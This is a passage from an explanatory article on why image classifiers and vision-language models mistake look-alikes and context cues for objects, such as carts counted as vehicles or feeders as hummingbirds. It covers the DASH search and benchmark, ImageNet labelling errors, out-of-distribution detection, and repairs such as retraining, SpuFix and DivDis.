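The yield also depends heavily on the collection. *GHOST* (2025), which generates misleading images rather than searching for real ones, ran the *DASH* search on the 118,000 photographs of COCO for comparison. For the model Qwen2.5-VL, the search found 57 images with written queries and 42 with generated queries. *GHOST* produced 2,816 misleading images for the same model, though it acknowledges that *DASH* does not aim for the highest count. For someone running a camera at a gate, the 99 real photographs may well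 be more useful than the 2,816 generated images, since they show scenes that actually occur.

### Transfer and the DASH-B benchmark

Some of these errors carry over to models that were not used in the search. DASH-B, a benchmark built from the search results, has 1,341 photographs without the object in question and 1,341 with it, covering 70 kinds of object. (The paper gives the total as 2,642, apparently a misprint for 2,682.) GPT-4o-mini scores highest on the *DASH* website's leaderboard, but the site shows examples that mislead it too. Similarly, ordinary classifiers with quite different designs gave the graffiti pictures the same wrong label. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the training data the networks share.

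The newest scores, dated March 2026, come from *Discriminative Hallucination Detection on DASH*, a page on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results from other sources. They are probably scores on DASH-B, but the page names the test only as "DASH".

| Model | Size (billions of weights) | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| OmniLMM | 12 | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 | 74.6% |
| InternVL-3.5 | 8 | 68.3% |
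| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 | 58.0% |
| InternVL-3.5 | 14 | 55.8% |

If the test is DASH-B, a model that always answers "Yes" gets 50 per cent, so the bottom two scores are poor. A model with 74.6 per cent accuracy that recognised 90 per cent of the real objects would have a false-positive rate of 41 per cent. LLaVA-1.6 is also called LLaVA-NeXT, and its low score may be because it was one of the models the search was designed to mislead. The 14-billion-parameter version of InternVL-3.5 did much worse than the 8-billion-parameter version, so a larger model is not always a safer choice. All five models are small compared with the best commercial models of 2026, so their scores are little guide to how those would perform.

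### What kinds of error the searches find

Most of the examples that Neuhaus and colleagues describe show an object's usual context without the object. Eucalyptus leaves trigger "koala", houses along a canal trigger "gondola", and an American flag triggers "flagpole" with no pole in view. A few of the finds are closer to true look-alikes. The front of another kind of shop shares many visible parts with a bookshop. A fountain has a jet of water like a fireboat's, and networks labelled many pictures of fountains "fireboat".

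The clusters in *DASH* are also mixed. Many show only a setting where the object would normally be found, while others contain something that resembles it. A tester should sort the images into these two groups before using them, because photographs of shopping carts are little help with a detector that responds to the painted lines of a parking bay.

Context cues make up a large share of the results partly because of the methods. The labellers of the ImageNet components looked for features outside the object. A car's wheels are part of the car, so a component for wheels would have passed as legitimate, even if it made the network accept every shopping cart as a car. A component for bicycles would likewise have passed in a "cyclist" category, even if it made the network accept bicycles without riders. The search is therefore good at finding context cues such as hummingbird feeders but very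 unlikely to find these two errors, which matter most in car parks and cycle lanes.

### The second model as a judge

The *DASH* search does not restrict where a feature lies, but it depends on the detector, which can be wrong in two ways.

If the detector overlooks a real object, the search reports a correct "Yes" as an error. People who checked a sample of the reported images judged that 87 per cent were clear errors, 5.2 per cent did contain the object and 7.8 per cent were ambiguous. If the sample is representative, about 49,000 of the 950,000 reported images contain the object. The images are good enough to show where a model has trouble, but somebody should check them individually before using them as a test.

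The detector can also report an object that isn't there. The search then counts the vision-language model's wrong "Yes" as correct and discards the picture. The toy car in the table of losses is an example. Suppose a vision-language model wrongly accepts 300 shopping carts as cars. If the detector accepts 30 per cent of them too, the search loses 90 and finds the other 210. But both models may have learned from similar web images and so make similar mistakes. If the detector accepts 80 per cent, the search finds only 60. If it accepts all 300, the search finds none, and the vision-language model appears faultless. Checking the pictures the search finds can't reveal these losses, because the discarded pictures are not among them.

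This probably removes more look-alikes than context cues, since a cart is more likely than an empty bay to trigger a false detection. The problem is worse for state conditions. A detector for "cyclist" may well respond to a parked bicycle, and the search then discards the picture the tester needs.

A tester can estimate how many errors the search misses by having people apply the membership rule to a random sample of the pictures where both models report the object. If 15 out of 300 turn out to be carts or toys, about 5 per cent of the discarded pictures are missed errors. People make mistakes too, as the corrected labels in the test by Li and colleagues show, but unlike a detector given only the word "car", they can apply a written rule about function or state.

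### Choosing between the methods

| | Component analysis | Search with a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Works on | Classifiers with a fixed list of categories | Models that answer questions |
| Needs from the classifier | Features, weights and labelled training pictures | Answers, and for generated queries also the model's internals |
| Other models needed | A network that resists small changes | An object detector, and a language model or image generator |
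| Human work | About 45 seconds per category, then checking photographs | Checking a sample of the finds |
| Tends to find | Features beside or behind the object | Context cues and some look-alikes |
| Tends to miss | Features on the object itself, such as wheels | Anything that also fools the detector |

Both methods can find only images that are in the collection. Re-LAION and OpenImages consist largely of photographs that people chose to take and share, and people rarely share grainy images of shopping carts seen from four metres up. The gate operator would do better to search the gate camera's own recordings.

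Nearest-neighbour search is useful on its own for finding false detections in large image collections. Once an operator has found one cart wrongly counted as a vehicle, a program can compare its embedding with those of all the other pictures labelled "vehicle" and show the closest hundred. This needs no second detector, because a person has already decided that the first picture is an error. The search finds more mistakes of a known kind, so the operator should also check a random sample of the labelled pictures for kinds that nobody has noticed yet.

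## Why ordinary test sets can miss these errors

A developer with no reason to expect errors on carts or bird feeders will usually test the classifier on a standard set of pictures and look at the overall score. That score can be excellent even if the classifier accepts most look-alikes. This can happen for several reasons, the simplest of which is arithmetic.

### A few look-alikes among thousands of pictures

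Suppose a test set for the vehicle detector has 10,000 pictures, including 20 of wheeled look-alikes such as carts and prams. The detector finds 97 per cent of the vehicles. It accepts 80 per cent of the look-alikes but only 0.5 per cent of the other non-vehicles. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Pictures | Labelled "vehicle" | Errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vehicles | 1,000 | 970 | 30 |
| Wheeled look-alikes | 20 | 16 | 16 |
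| Other non-vehicles | 8,980 | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,031 | 91 |

Accuracy is 99.1 per cent and precision is 970/1,031, or 94 per cent. Correcting every error on look-alikes would raise accuracy by only 0.16 points, which is less than the margin of error for a test of this size, about 0.2 points either way.

Now suppose a warehouse installs the same detector, and 2,700 of its 9,000 non-vehicles are hand trucks, wheeled cages and other look-alikes. The detector accepts 2,160 of these and about 32 of the other non-vehicles, so its precision falls to 970/3,162, or 31 per cent. The detector has not changed, but its overall false-positive rate depends on the mix of pictures:

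overall false-positive rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Here q is the share of look-alikes among the non-vehicles, a is the false-positive rate on look-alikes, and b is the false-positive rate on the other non-vehicles. The next table keeps a, b and recall fixed, with one vehicle in every ten pictures.

| Look-alikes among non-vehicles | Accuracy | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2% | 99.1% | 94% |
| 2% | 97.8% | 84% |
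| 10% | 92.1% | 56% |
| 30% | 77.8% | 31% |

A developer who measures a and b separately can work out the precision for any site. Twenty look-alikes give only a rough value for a, between about 56 and 94 per cent, but that range still puts precision in the warehouse between 27 and 39 per cent. Twenty pictures are therefore enough for a warning if someone counts them separately. At the same rate of 20 in 10,000, a smaller random set of 1,000 pictures has a 14 per cent chance of containing no look-alikes.

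Rare kinds of picture have just as little effect on real scores. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test. Among the 31,448 pictures with a single valid category, they marked 410 as renditions, such as toys and drawings. The network EffNetV2 correctly classified 79.0 per cent of the renditions and 88.8 per cent of all single-category pictures. Leaving the renditions out would raise its score by only 0.13 points. Accuracy on these 410 pictures does not measure false positives, though, because the new labels give a toy or drawing the category's name and add a note that it is a rendition.

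### Pictures found by searching for a name

Look-alikes are rare in many test sets because of how people collect the pictures. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes the two steps ImageNet's creators followed. First, they entered each category's name into several search engines, along with variations such as "whippet dog" for "whippet". The search term determined a picture's would-be label. Then paid workers looked at a grid of results next to a description of the category and selected every picture that contained such an object. The creators kept a picture if a convincing majority of workers selected it.

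A search for "hummingbird" will presumably also find some feeders with no bird. The workers don't select these pictures, so the test set lacks the images that would show whether a classifier relies on feeders. A feeder without a hummingbird can enter only through a search for something else, such as a search for "squirrel" that finds one sitting on a feeder. As a result, a context cue in the test set nearly always appears with its object. Anyone who builds a test set this way could keep the rejected pictures as negative examples, after checking that the object is missing.

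ImageNet's training and validation sets come from the same procedure, so a cue that predicts the label in one also predicts it in the other. Tsipras and colleagues examined 10,000 validation pictures and found 2,156 with objects from more than one category. In 650 of these, most people chose a main object other than the one in ImageNet's label. Classifiers still predicted ImageNet's label much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. For example, many pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, also show a more prominent military uniform. The team suggests that classifiers have learned that uniforms often appear in pictures with this label, a shortcut that raises their scores on this test.

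A test set that developers build themselves can also lack look-alikes. If the developers of a cyclist detector search for "cyclist" to find positive examples and "empty street" to find negative ones, they may not collect any images of parked bicycles. A detector that labels every image containing a bicycle as a cyclist would then pass the test.

### The tank detector that learned the weather

A well-known story describes a test set that missed this kind of error. The US Army wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks, so researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each group, and it classified the other half perfectly. But it did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish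 cloudy days from sunny ones.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by Gwern, collects many versions of the story, going back to the early 1990s, and reports finding no original source. The versions contradict each other. In some, the tanks appear on sunny days. In others, the network is supposed to distinguish American tanks from Russian ones, or it responds to the time of day or to how the film was developed.

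Gwern thinks the tank story probably began with a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. In 1964, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall described a real project that looked for tanks in aerial photographs, but neither their paper nor Kanal's later recollections mention such a failure. The project's preparatory studies already included a step to remove differences in overall brightness.

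Another popular anecdote is about a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. That network existed, but Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice.

Gwern accepts that biased image collections are a real problem but recommends using documented examples. The tank story also exaggerates what usually happens, because its network goes from perfect to useless. A classifier that mistakes feeders for hummingbirds may still be right about most pictures, which makes the error harder to notice.

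### Labels that contain the same mistake

The workers who confirmed ImageNet's pictures saw one proposed label at a time and did not know what the other 999 categories were. Tsipras and colleagues repeated this step with several possible labels for each picture, showing each label on its own. For nearly 40 per cent of the pictures, people accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's. Even when they saw only one object in a picture, they sometimes accepted as many as ten labels for it, but they accepted far fewer when they had to choose from a list.

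If a search returns something that resembles the category, the workers may well confirm it, because they are also judging by appearance. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, found a test picture labelled "bee" that shows a bee-fly, a fly that looks like a bee. The network they were studying classified it as "fly", and the test counted this as an error. They also found 797 validation pictures with exact copies in the training set, and in every case the copy had a different label. Often both labels were acceptable, since one picture can show two things, but each copy's label came from the search term that had returned it.

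Volkov and colleagues estimate that about 12 per cent of the pictures in the original validation set, some 6,000, are mislabelled. Of these, 1,886 show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Under the original labels, a classifier gets credit for these pictures only if it reports an object that is not there. The new scoring leaves them out, so classifiers no longer get that credit, but they also lose no marks for false positives on these pictures.

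Some classifiers repeat the wrong labels. The strongest network in the comparison by Volkov and colleagues, EVA-02, agreed with the original label on about 43,940 of the 48,114 pictures that show a valid category. The original label was valid in at most 42,570 of these cases, because that is how many pictures with a valid original label the network got right under the new labels. It therefore gave the wrong original label for at least 1,370 pictures, about a third of the 4,150 pictures in this group with wrong labels. Some of these may be confusions anyone would make, such as mixing up two similar snakes, and others may be errors the network learned from training labels made in the same way. In an earlier relabelling, *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) found that recent classifiers' gains were substantially smaller on new labels than on the original ones, which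 suggested that some progress on ImageNet came from matching its labels.

Wrong labels can hide the difference between a bad detector and a good one. Suppose labellers mark 10 of the 20 look-alikes in the vehicle test as vehicles. A detector that accepts 80 per cent of each half gets 8 false positives on the correctly labelled look-alikes and 2 apparent misses on the mislabelled ones. A detector that rejects all 20 has no false positives but 10 apparent misses, so both detectors have 10 errors. If the labellers mislabelled more than half of the look-alikes, the worse detector would get the better score.

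Vehicle datasets contain wrong labels too. For *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets*, Chan, Li and colleagues (2024) removed 612 vehicle boxes, 8.2 per cent of the total, from the driving dataset KITTI MoSeg because the boxes contained no visible vehicle or duplicated another box. The dataset's creators had converted many of these boxes from three-dimensional data, so most of the errors probably have nothing to do with look-alikes. But a test with such labels can count a model as wrong for not detecting a vehicle where none is visible.

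Using models to help with labelling can reduce such errors or add to them. Volkov and colleagues showed their labellers suggestions from a detector and a CLIP-type model, and they acknowledge that the suggestions may have influenced some labels. But when GPT-4o's answer differed from the labellers' on a set of difficult pictures, the labellers accepted or included it about half the time, which corrected mistakes that would otherwise have remained.

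### Sorting the errors that remain

Vasudevan and colleagues examined the errors of ViT-3B, a network with three billion weights, one by one. They used 20,000 validation pictures for which earlier researchers had listed all the acceptable labels they knew of. The network made 676 apparent errors. A panel of five reviewers decided that 298 of these were correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the labels. They sorted the other 378 into four kinds.

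| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Confusion of similar categories | 64.0% | Wall clock labelled "sundial" |
| Object not on the list but similar to a category on it | 14.3% | Chinchilla labelled "hamster" |
| Spurious correlation | 13.8% | Desk with a mouse and monitor labelled "desktop computer" |
| Untypical member of a category | 7.9% | Stove labelled "hamper" |

The panel rated 41 per cent of the errors as major, meaning obvious to anyone who understands the categories. The second row consists of look-alikes and the third mainly of context cues. The two rows together account for 106 errors, about 0.5 per cent of the pictures, so a network could make all 106 and still have an excellent score.

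The panel also sampled errors from ImageNetV2, a newer test set, and found similar proportions. But ImageNetV2 closely follows the original collection procedure, so this does not show that the proportions would hold for pictures from a street camera.

In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) wrote a program to sort errors by type and ran it on 962 models. The program checks the mildest explanation first and stops when one fits. It classes an error as a spurious correlation if the predicted category and a category really in the picture form one of 1,019 pairs that often occur together. One example is the prediction "ski" for a picture of a ski mask and mountains with no skis. In more accurate models, a smaller share of errors were severe ones that the program could not explain. But for man-made objects, spurious correlations made up a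 growing share of errors as accuracy improved, reaching 15 per cent in the best models.

The program's explanations often differ from the panel's on the errors that matter most here. For ViT-3B, the two matched on 73 per cent of the errors the program could explain, but most of those were confusions of similar categories. The program identified only 7 of the panel's 52 spurious correlations and 20 of the 54 errors on objects outside the list, partly because it favours milder explanations. Peychev and colleagues thought the panel was clearly right in only 32 of the 85 cases where the two gave different explanations, but the program may still miss many spurious correlations.

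Both studies start from errors on ImageNet pictures, so neither can reveal a problem with a kind of picture that ImageNet does not contain. The program is also limited to pairs in which both members are among the 1,000 categories. "Bird feeder" is not one of them, so the program can't link feeders with hummingbirds. A person on the panel could recognise a feeder, but only in a test picture that the network got wrong.

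The panel also started from apparent errors, so, as Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge, it did not look at pictures where the label was wrong and every model gave the same wrong answer. According to Peychev and colleagues, the relabelling by Beyer's team had a similar gap, because people checked only the pictures on which six selected models disagreed. If a team's test set has no parked bicycles, reviewing every error on it won't reveal that the detector counts them as cyclists.

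### High confidence and unfamiliar pictures

A low output for look-alikes would at least warn the user, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee one. In the earlier toy example, the detector gave the shopping cart a probability of 0.88. Researchers have developed many methods for flagging unfamiliar pictures, a task called out-of-distribution detection. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the two most common approaches measure something other than whether a picture is unfamiliar.

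The first approach flags a picture when its highest softmax probability is low. Softmax only compares the listed categories, so this does not show whether the object belongs to any of them. The second approach compares the picture's features with those of the training pictures. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = min over c of (e − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ_c)

Here e is the picture's list of features, μ_c is the average for category c, and Σ describes how the features vary within categories. If the features vary independently, D² is the sum of the squared differences from the average, with each difference measured in standard deviations before squaring.

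Take the features for wheels, body and windscreen from the first toy detector, and suppose that they vary independently among cars, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Windscreens vary most because they are often out of view. With "car" as the only category, the distances are:

| Picture | Wheels | Body | Windscreen | D² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average car | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Shopping cart | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 3.1 |
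| Half-hidden car | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Cow | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 133 |

This method easily flags the cow. But any threshold low enough to flag the cart would also flag the half-hidden car.

Li, Lu and colleagues found the same problem in a real network. They trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used this distance to flag dogs. The AUC was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily because nothing in training required the network to distinguish them.

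The team also tested larger networks trained on ImageNet. Measuring distance with only the most useful combinations of features raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average. But choosing those combinations required examples of the unfamiliar pictures, and combinations that worked for one collection made the results worse on others. A gate operator would therefore need pictures of carts to tune the method for carts, and the tuned method might be worse at flagging something else.

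Other recent findings are mostly consistent with this. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) reports that networks assign an unfamiliar picture to a category because the picture partly activates that category's main features. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that many methods work well on pictures very different from the training set but poorly on similar ones, such as vehicles of a kind not seen in training.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) seems to find the opposite. It tested 40 methods on seven benchmarks and found that most were worse at detecting foreign marks in a picture when the marks looked different from the region the classifier relies on. For a classifier of red skin lesions, the AUC of a method based on Mahalanobis distance was 31.5 per cent higher for red ink than for black ink. However, the ink was added to a picture of a real lesion, whereas a cart is the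 main object, and its resemblance to a car moves its features closer to those of cars. The result therefore does not show that these methods would flag carts, only that they can also miss things that look quite different.

Even a perfect method for flagging unfamiliar pictures might not help when a detector labels parked bicycles "cyclist". If the training set already includes parked bicycles, they are familiar, so the method would not flag them.

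### Whether a rare error matters

An error too rare to affect a test of 10,000 pictures is sometimes also too rare to matter in use. If the test pictures are a random sample from the gate, the 16 accepted look-alikes make up only 1.6 per cent of the 1,031 reported vehicles. An operator who just wants to know whether the car park is nearly full can ignore them.

But many test sets are not random samples from where the classifier will be used. How often something appears in ImageNet depends on what people photograph and what search engines return, so it is a poor guide to how often carts pass a particular gate. Even a random sample from the gate can go out of date, for instance if a supermarket opens next door.

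Errors may also come in clusters. If all 16 carts pass within one busy hour, that hour's count is wrong by 16 just when the operator needs it. Accuracy also gives every error the same weight, although mistaking a parked bicycle for a cyclist matters little in a monthly count but could matter more if it makes a car brake suddenly.

A test set may also be too small to include rare look-alikes. If a random sample of 10,000 pictures contains no carts, carts could still appear in up to 0.03 per cent of pictures, at 95 per cent confidence. A camera that takes a million pictures a year could record up to 300 carts, and a detector that mistakes 80 per cent of them for vehicles would add 240 to the count, possibly without anyone reporting a mistake. Whether 240 is too many depends on how the operator uses the count.

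## Finding the cause and repairing the classifier

Once a test shows that the gate detector counts shopping carts, its developers need to know which part of the picture produces the label. A detector that responds to the cart's wheels needs a different repair from one that responds to the painted bay underneath.

### Heat maps

A heat map highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced a classifier's score. Grad-CAM, a common method, uses a late layer of a convolutional network, where each feature still has a separate value for every region of the picture. The brightness of region r is

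M(r) = max(0, Σ gⱼ Aⱼ(r))

Here Aⱼ(r) is the value of feature j in that region, and gⱼ is the average rate at which the category's score rises with that feature. Suppose a wheel feature has g = 3 and a value of 0.9 at the cart's front wheel, and a wire-mesh feature has g = −1 and a value of 0.8 at the basket. The wheel's brightness is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. The basket's sum is −0.8, which the formula replaces with 0, so the map doesn't show that the mesh lowered the category's score.

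A heat map shows where the influential pixels are but not how the network uses them. If the map for a ridden bicycle is bright over both the bicycle and the rider, the network may require both, or either alone may be enough. Neuhaus and colleagues note that attempts to find spurious features with such maps have had mixed success, and that the maps work better for networks trained to resist small changes to their input.

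People also have to interpret the maps. Salient ImageNet, a project hosted by the University of Maryland, asked five annotators to judge from highlighted pictures what individual features of a network focused on. For one feature in the category "bicycle-built-for-two", ImageNet's name for a tandem, four annotators chose "Separate Object" and explained that the focus was on people. The fifth chose the bike, with a confidence of 1, while the others gave 4 or 5. For another feature, all five chose "Separate Object", and four mentioned people.

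Riders are only a context cue for a tandem detector, which should also find a riderless tandem leaning against a wall. In a cyclist detector, features that respond to riders would be detecting something the rule requires. The annotators' judgements don't show that the network would label two people on a bench as a tandem. Neuhaus and colleagues raise this objection to the project's approach in general. They report that adding noise to the suspect areas affected accuracy about as much as adding it to the object, which leaves it unclear whether the suspect features alone can trigger a label.

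### Changing one thing in the picture

A stronger test is to change one thing in a picture and see how much the score changes. For the cyclist detector, a tester could prepare four versions of one street scene, showing a person and a bicycle, only the person, only the bicycle, and neither. The scores here are invented.

| Scene | Score s | Probability p |
|---|---:|---:|
| Empty street | −4 | 0.02 |
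| Person only | −3 | 0.05 |
| Bicycle only | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Person riding the bicycle | 2.5 | 0.92 |

The bicycle raises the score by 5.5 and the person raises it by 1, whether or not the other is present. The detector therefore adds the two pieces of evidence without checking whether the person is riding, and it would probably give a similar score to someone pushing the bicycle. If it followed the rule, its score would rise sharply only when the person is riding. Scores are better for this comparison than probabilities, which barely change near 0 and 1.

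Erasing a cart's wheels from a picture tests whether they affect the score, but the erasing can itself affect the score. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that a mask cut to an object's outline still shows its shape, while a rectangular mask may hide much of the picture and look unrealistic. A control edit helps separate the two effects. If erasing the wheels from 50 carts lowers the score by 3 points on average, and erasing patches of the same size from the baskets lowers it by 0.4, the wheels matter. If neither edit lowers the score much, the wheels and the metal body may each be enough for the label, and erasing both at once tests this. For a state condition, real photographs of the same bicycle with and without its rider avoid editing altogether.

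### Adding look-alikes to the training set

The most direct repair is to add pictures of carts labeled "not a vehicle" to the training data and retrain the detector. *DASH* tested this approach on PaliGemma, a vision-language model with three billion weights, using the misleading pictures its search had found. For each object, the training data included 200 pictures without it, for which the correct answer was "No", and 400 pictures with it. *DASH* held one cluster of misleading pictures per object out of training to test whether the repair would carry over to a new kind of picture.

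The team trained the classifier twice. In the first run, all the pictures containing the object came from a web search. In the second, they replaced some of these with training pictures from Objects365, a collection of everyday scenes.

| | Before | First run | Second run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misleading pictures correctly answered "No" | 0% | 77.7% | 57.6% |
| Recall on ImageNet | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.4% |
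| Recall on COCO | 84.0% | 80.4% | 88.8% |
| Recall on Objects365 | 69.0% | 56.6% | 73.0% |

The first row starts at zero because the search kept only pictures that misled the model. The first run corrected most of these errors, but recall on Objects365 fell by 12 points. The team suggests that recall fell because the web pictures showed each object prominently, whereas objects in Objects365 are often small. Adding suitable positive examples in the second run raised recall above its original level, although the model rejected fewer of the misleading pictures than after the first run. Someone who adds carts to the gate detector's training set should therefore also add small, distant and half-hidden cars.

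The second version also reduced the false-positive rate on the DASH-B benchmark from 74 to 54 per cent. The effect on recall there is unclear, because the paper gives the original model's recall as 86.4 per cent in one table and 97.7 per cent in another. The repaired model's recall was 90.0 per cent, so recall either rose by 3.6 points or fell by 7.7. Accuracy rose by about 12 points in the first case and 6 in the second. Scores for captioning and answering general questions about pictures fell slightly.

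In principle, this repair can work for all five kinds of non-instance, as long as the picture shows the difference and the network can extract it. The experiment mainly tests context cues and chance resemblances, because the *DASH* search discards pictures that also fool its object detector. The repair also depends on someone knowing which look-alikes to add. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) similarly criticizes methods that rebalance training data, because they often require knowing exactly how the new pictures will differ from the old ones.

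### Labelling the object and its state separately

Some datasets already record whether a bicycle has a rider separately from the bicycle itself. Developers can train a detector in the same way, with one output for "bicycle" and another for "ridden". A short program then applies the written rule:

cyclist = bicycle and ridden

Training for "ridden" should use only pictures that contain a bicycle, so that the bicycle's presence cannot predict the answer and the network has to use something else. The network could still learn a shortcut if a person appears in every ridden example and in none of the others, because it could then fit the labels by detecting people. The pictures of bicycles that aren't being ridden should therefore include people pushing them, locking them up and walking past them.

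Separate outputs also make errors easier to diagnose. If the detector reports a parked bicycle as a cyclist, the developers can check whether "ridden" was wrong. A city that later wants to count parked bicycles can change the rule to "bicycle and not ridden" without retraining the network. But both outputs have to be right. If the detector finds 95 per cent of ridden bicycles and correctly marks 95 per cent of those as ridden, it reports only about 90 per cent of cyclists.

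This repair targets objects in the wrong state. The same design could use a label such as "toy" or "picture" to exclude replicas and depictions, or "self-propelled" to exclude carts. The repair does little about tree foliage that looks like a bicycle, because there the "bicycle" output is wrong. The argument for this repair is based on how training works, so developers should compare it with a single "cyclist" output on their own pictures before relying on it.

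### Subtracting a feature from the score

Neuhaus and colleagues also propose a repair called SpuFix, which requires no retraining and no new labels once someone has identified the harmful components. Their search method splits the score for a category into contributions α from different components, such as one for a hummingbird's body and one for a bird feeder. SpuFix removes a harmful component's contribution whenever it is positive:

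new score = s − Σ max(αₗ, 0)

The sum covers only the components that people have marked as spurious. The table extends the earlier invented hummingbird example.

| Picture | α for bird | α for feeder | Old score | New score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bird without a feeder | +2 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Feeder without a bird | −2 | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Clear bird at a feeder | +2 | +4 | 8 | 4 |
| Distant bird at a feeder | −1 | +4 | 5 | 1 |

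The feeder alone no longer scores higher than a bird. But the distant hummingbird also loses most of its score, so the classifier may now put it in another category.

To use SpuFix on a different network, the team finds the direction in that network's features that varies most closely with the original component across the category's training pictures, then subtracts that direction's positive contribution. The table shows the average AUC on Spurious ImageNet, their set of photographs that contain a misleading feature but not the object.

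| Network | AUC before | AUC after | Change in ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 used for the search | 0.630 | 0.763 | −0.6 points |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on 1,000 categories | 0.803 | 0.819 | none |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | none |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet-21k, then the 1,000 | 0.910 | 0.913 | none |
| ViT-L, a CLIP model | 0.912 | 0.914 | none |

The ResNet-50 improved the most, but the test favours it because the team chose the photographs partly for their high values of the contributions that SpuFix subtracts. The gains for the other networks are fairer evidence, and they are small. Neuhaus and colleagues regard the ResNet-50's small loss of accuracy as mostly a good sign. In many test pictures labelled "puck" or "balance beam", the object has been cropped out, so the network had been getting the answer right from context alone.

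SpuFix is suited to pictures that show the context without the object, and could also help with some chance resemblances. It would probably not stop the gate detector from counting carts as cars. SpuFix subtracts contributions that measure how far a picture departs from the average for its category, and the average car has wheels. A cart with equally prominent wheels has a wheel contribution of about zero, so there is almost nothing to subtract. The same is true of a parked bicycle classified as a "cyclist" if every training picture in that category contains a bicycle.

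### Training several classifiers and asking which is right

When the labels fit more than one rule, developers can train classifiers that follow different rules and ask a person to choose between them. This is one way to attempt to extend a concept from a narrow training context to a more general one, a problem described in *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023). The paper's example is death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. That definition failed once surgeons could stop a patient's heart and restart it, because features that had always occurred together no longer did. The paper contains no experiments.

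Lee, Yao and Finn tested a method of this kind, DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). The network has one shared set of features and two or more final parts, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. Training minimises

L = Σ (error on the labelled pictures) + λ₁ Σ (mutual information between heads) + λ₂ Σ (imbalance penalty)

The first term makes every head fit the labels. The second uses a separate set of unlabelled pictures and makes each head's answers as uninformative as possible about the other heads' answers. The third discourages a head from giving nearly the same answer to every unlabelled picture. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the last two terms.

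It would be simpler to reward the heads for disagreeing, but a head could then just reverse another head's answers while using the same feature. Mutual information avoids this. For two heads that each answer "Yes" to half of the unlabelled pictures, it works out as follows:

| Relation between the two heads | Pictures on which they disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always the same answer | 0% | 0.69 |
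| Always the opposite answer | 100% | 0.69 |
| Unrelated answers | 50% | 0 |

After training, the program finds the unlabelled pictures on which the heads differ most. A person labels a few of them, and the program keeps the head with the most correct answers. At the gate, for example, one head might label a cart "vehicle" while another does not, and the person would use the written rule to decide whether the cart counts as a vehicle.

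This is a better way to choose pictures for labelling than picking the ones a single classifier is unsure about. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a classifier that has learned a shortcut can be both wrong and confident. The toy vehicle detector was fairly sure about the cart, so a search for uncertain pictures would probably have missed it.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures of waterbirds and land birds. In the labelled pictures, every waterbird had a water background and every land bird had a land background, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background gave the worst result. DivDis scored 82.4 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for two networks trained separately. Letting a person choose between those two networks raised the figure only to 36.0 per cent, presumably because both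 had learned the background. By default, DivDis needed 16 extra labels.

DivDis did less well on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0 per cent. A rival method, JTT, reached 81.1 per cent, but only when the team used labels identifying the problem groups to choose its settings. Without those labels, JTT fell to 40.6 per cent, while DivDis stayed at 55.0. DivDis is therefore most useful when nobody knows what the shortcut is, but it can still fail.

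Aligned AI, a company that works on concept extrapolation, published a demonstration based on the story of the tank detector. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman trained a classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and forests photographed on dark days, and it learned to tell them apart by brightness. Their algorithm then produced a second classifier that also fitted the labels, and they argue that the two pictures on which the classifiers differed most were enough to show which one was right. The post shows sample pictures but gives no error rates and leaves the technical details to a later paper, so it is much weaker evidence than the bird experiment.

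These methods can address any of the five kinds of non-instance, but only if the unlabelled pictures include enough examples of that kind. If one picture in a hundred shows a cart, the rules "has wheels" and "is a motor vehicle" classify the other 99 identically. The two rules therefore have high mutual information, so training would tend to make the heads differ in some other way. *DASH*-style searches or the gate camera's recordings could supply more pictures of carts. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) also trains a varied set of classifiers, and *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to do so without a separate unlabelled collection.

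### Training on human judgements of similarity

A more general approach is to change which things the network represents as similar. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, November 2025) describes such a method from Google DeepMind. It uses the odd-one-out task, in which people see three pictures and choose the one that doesn't belong.

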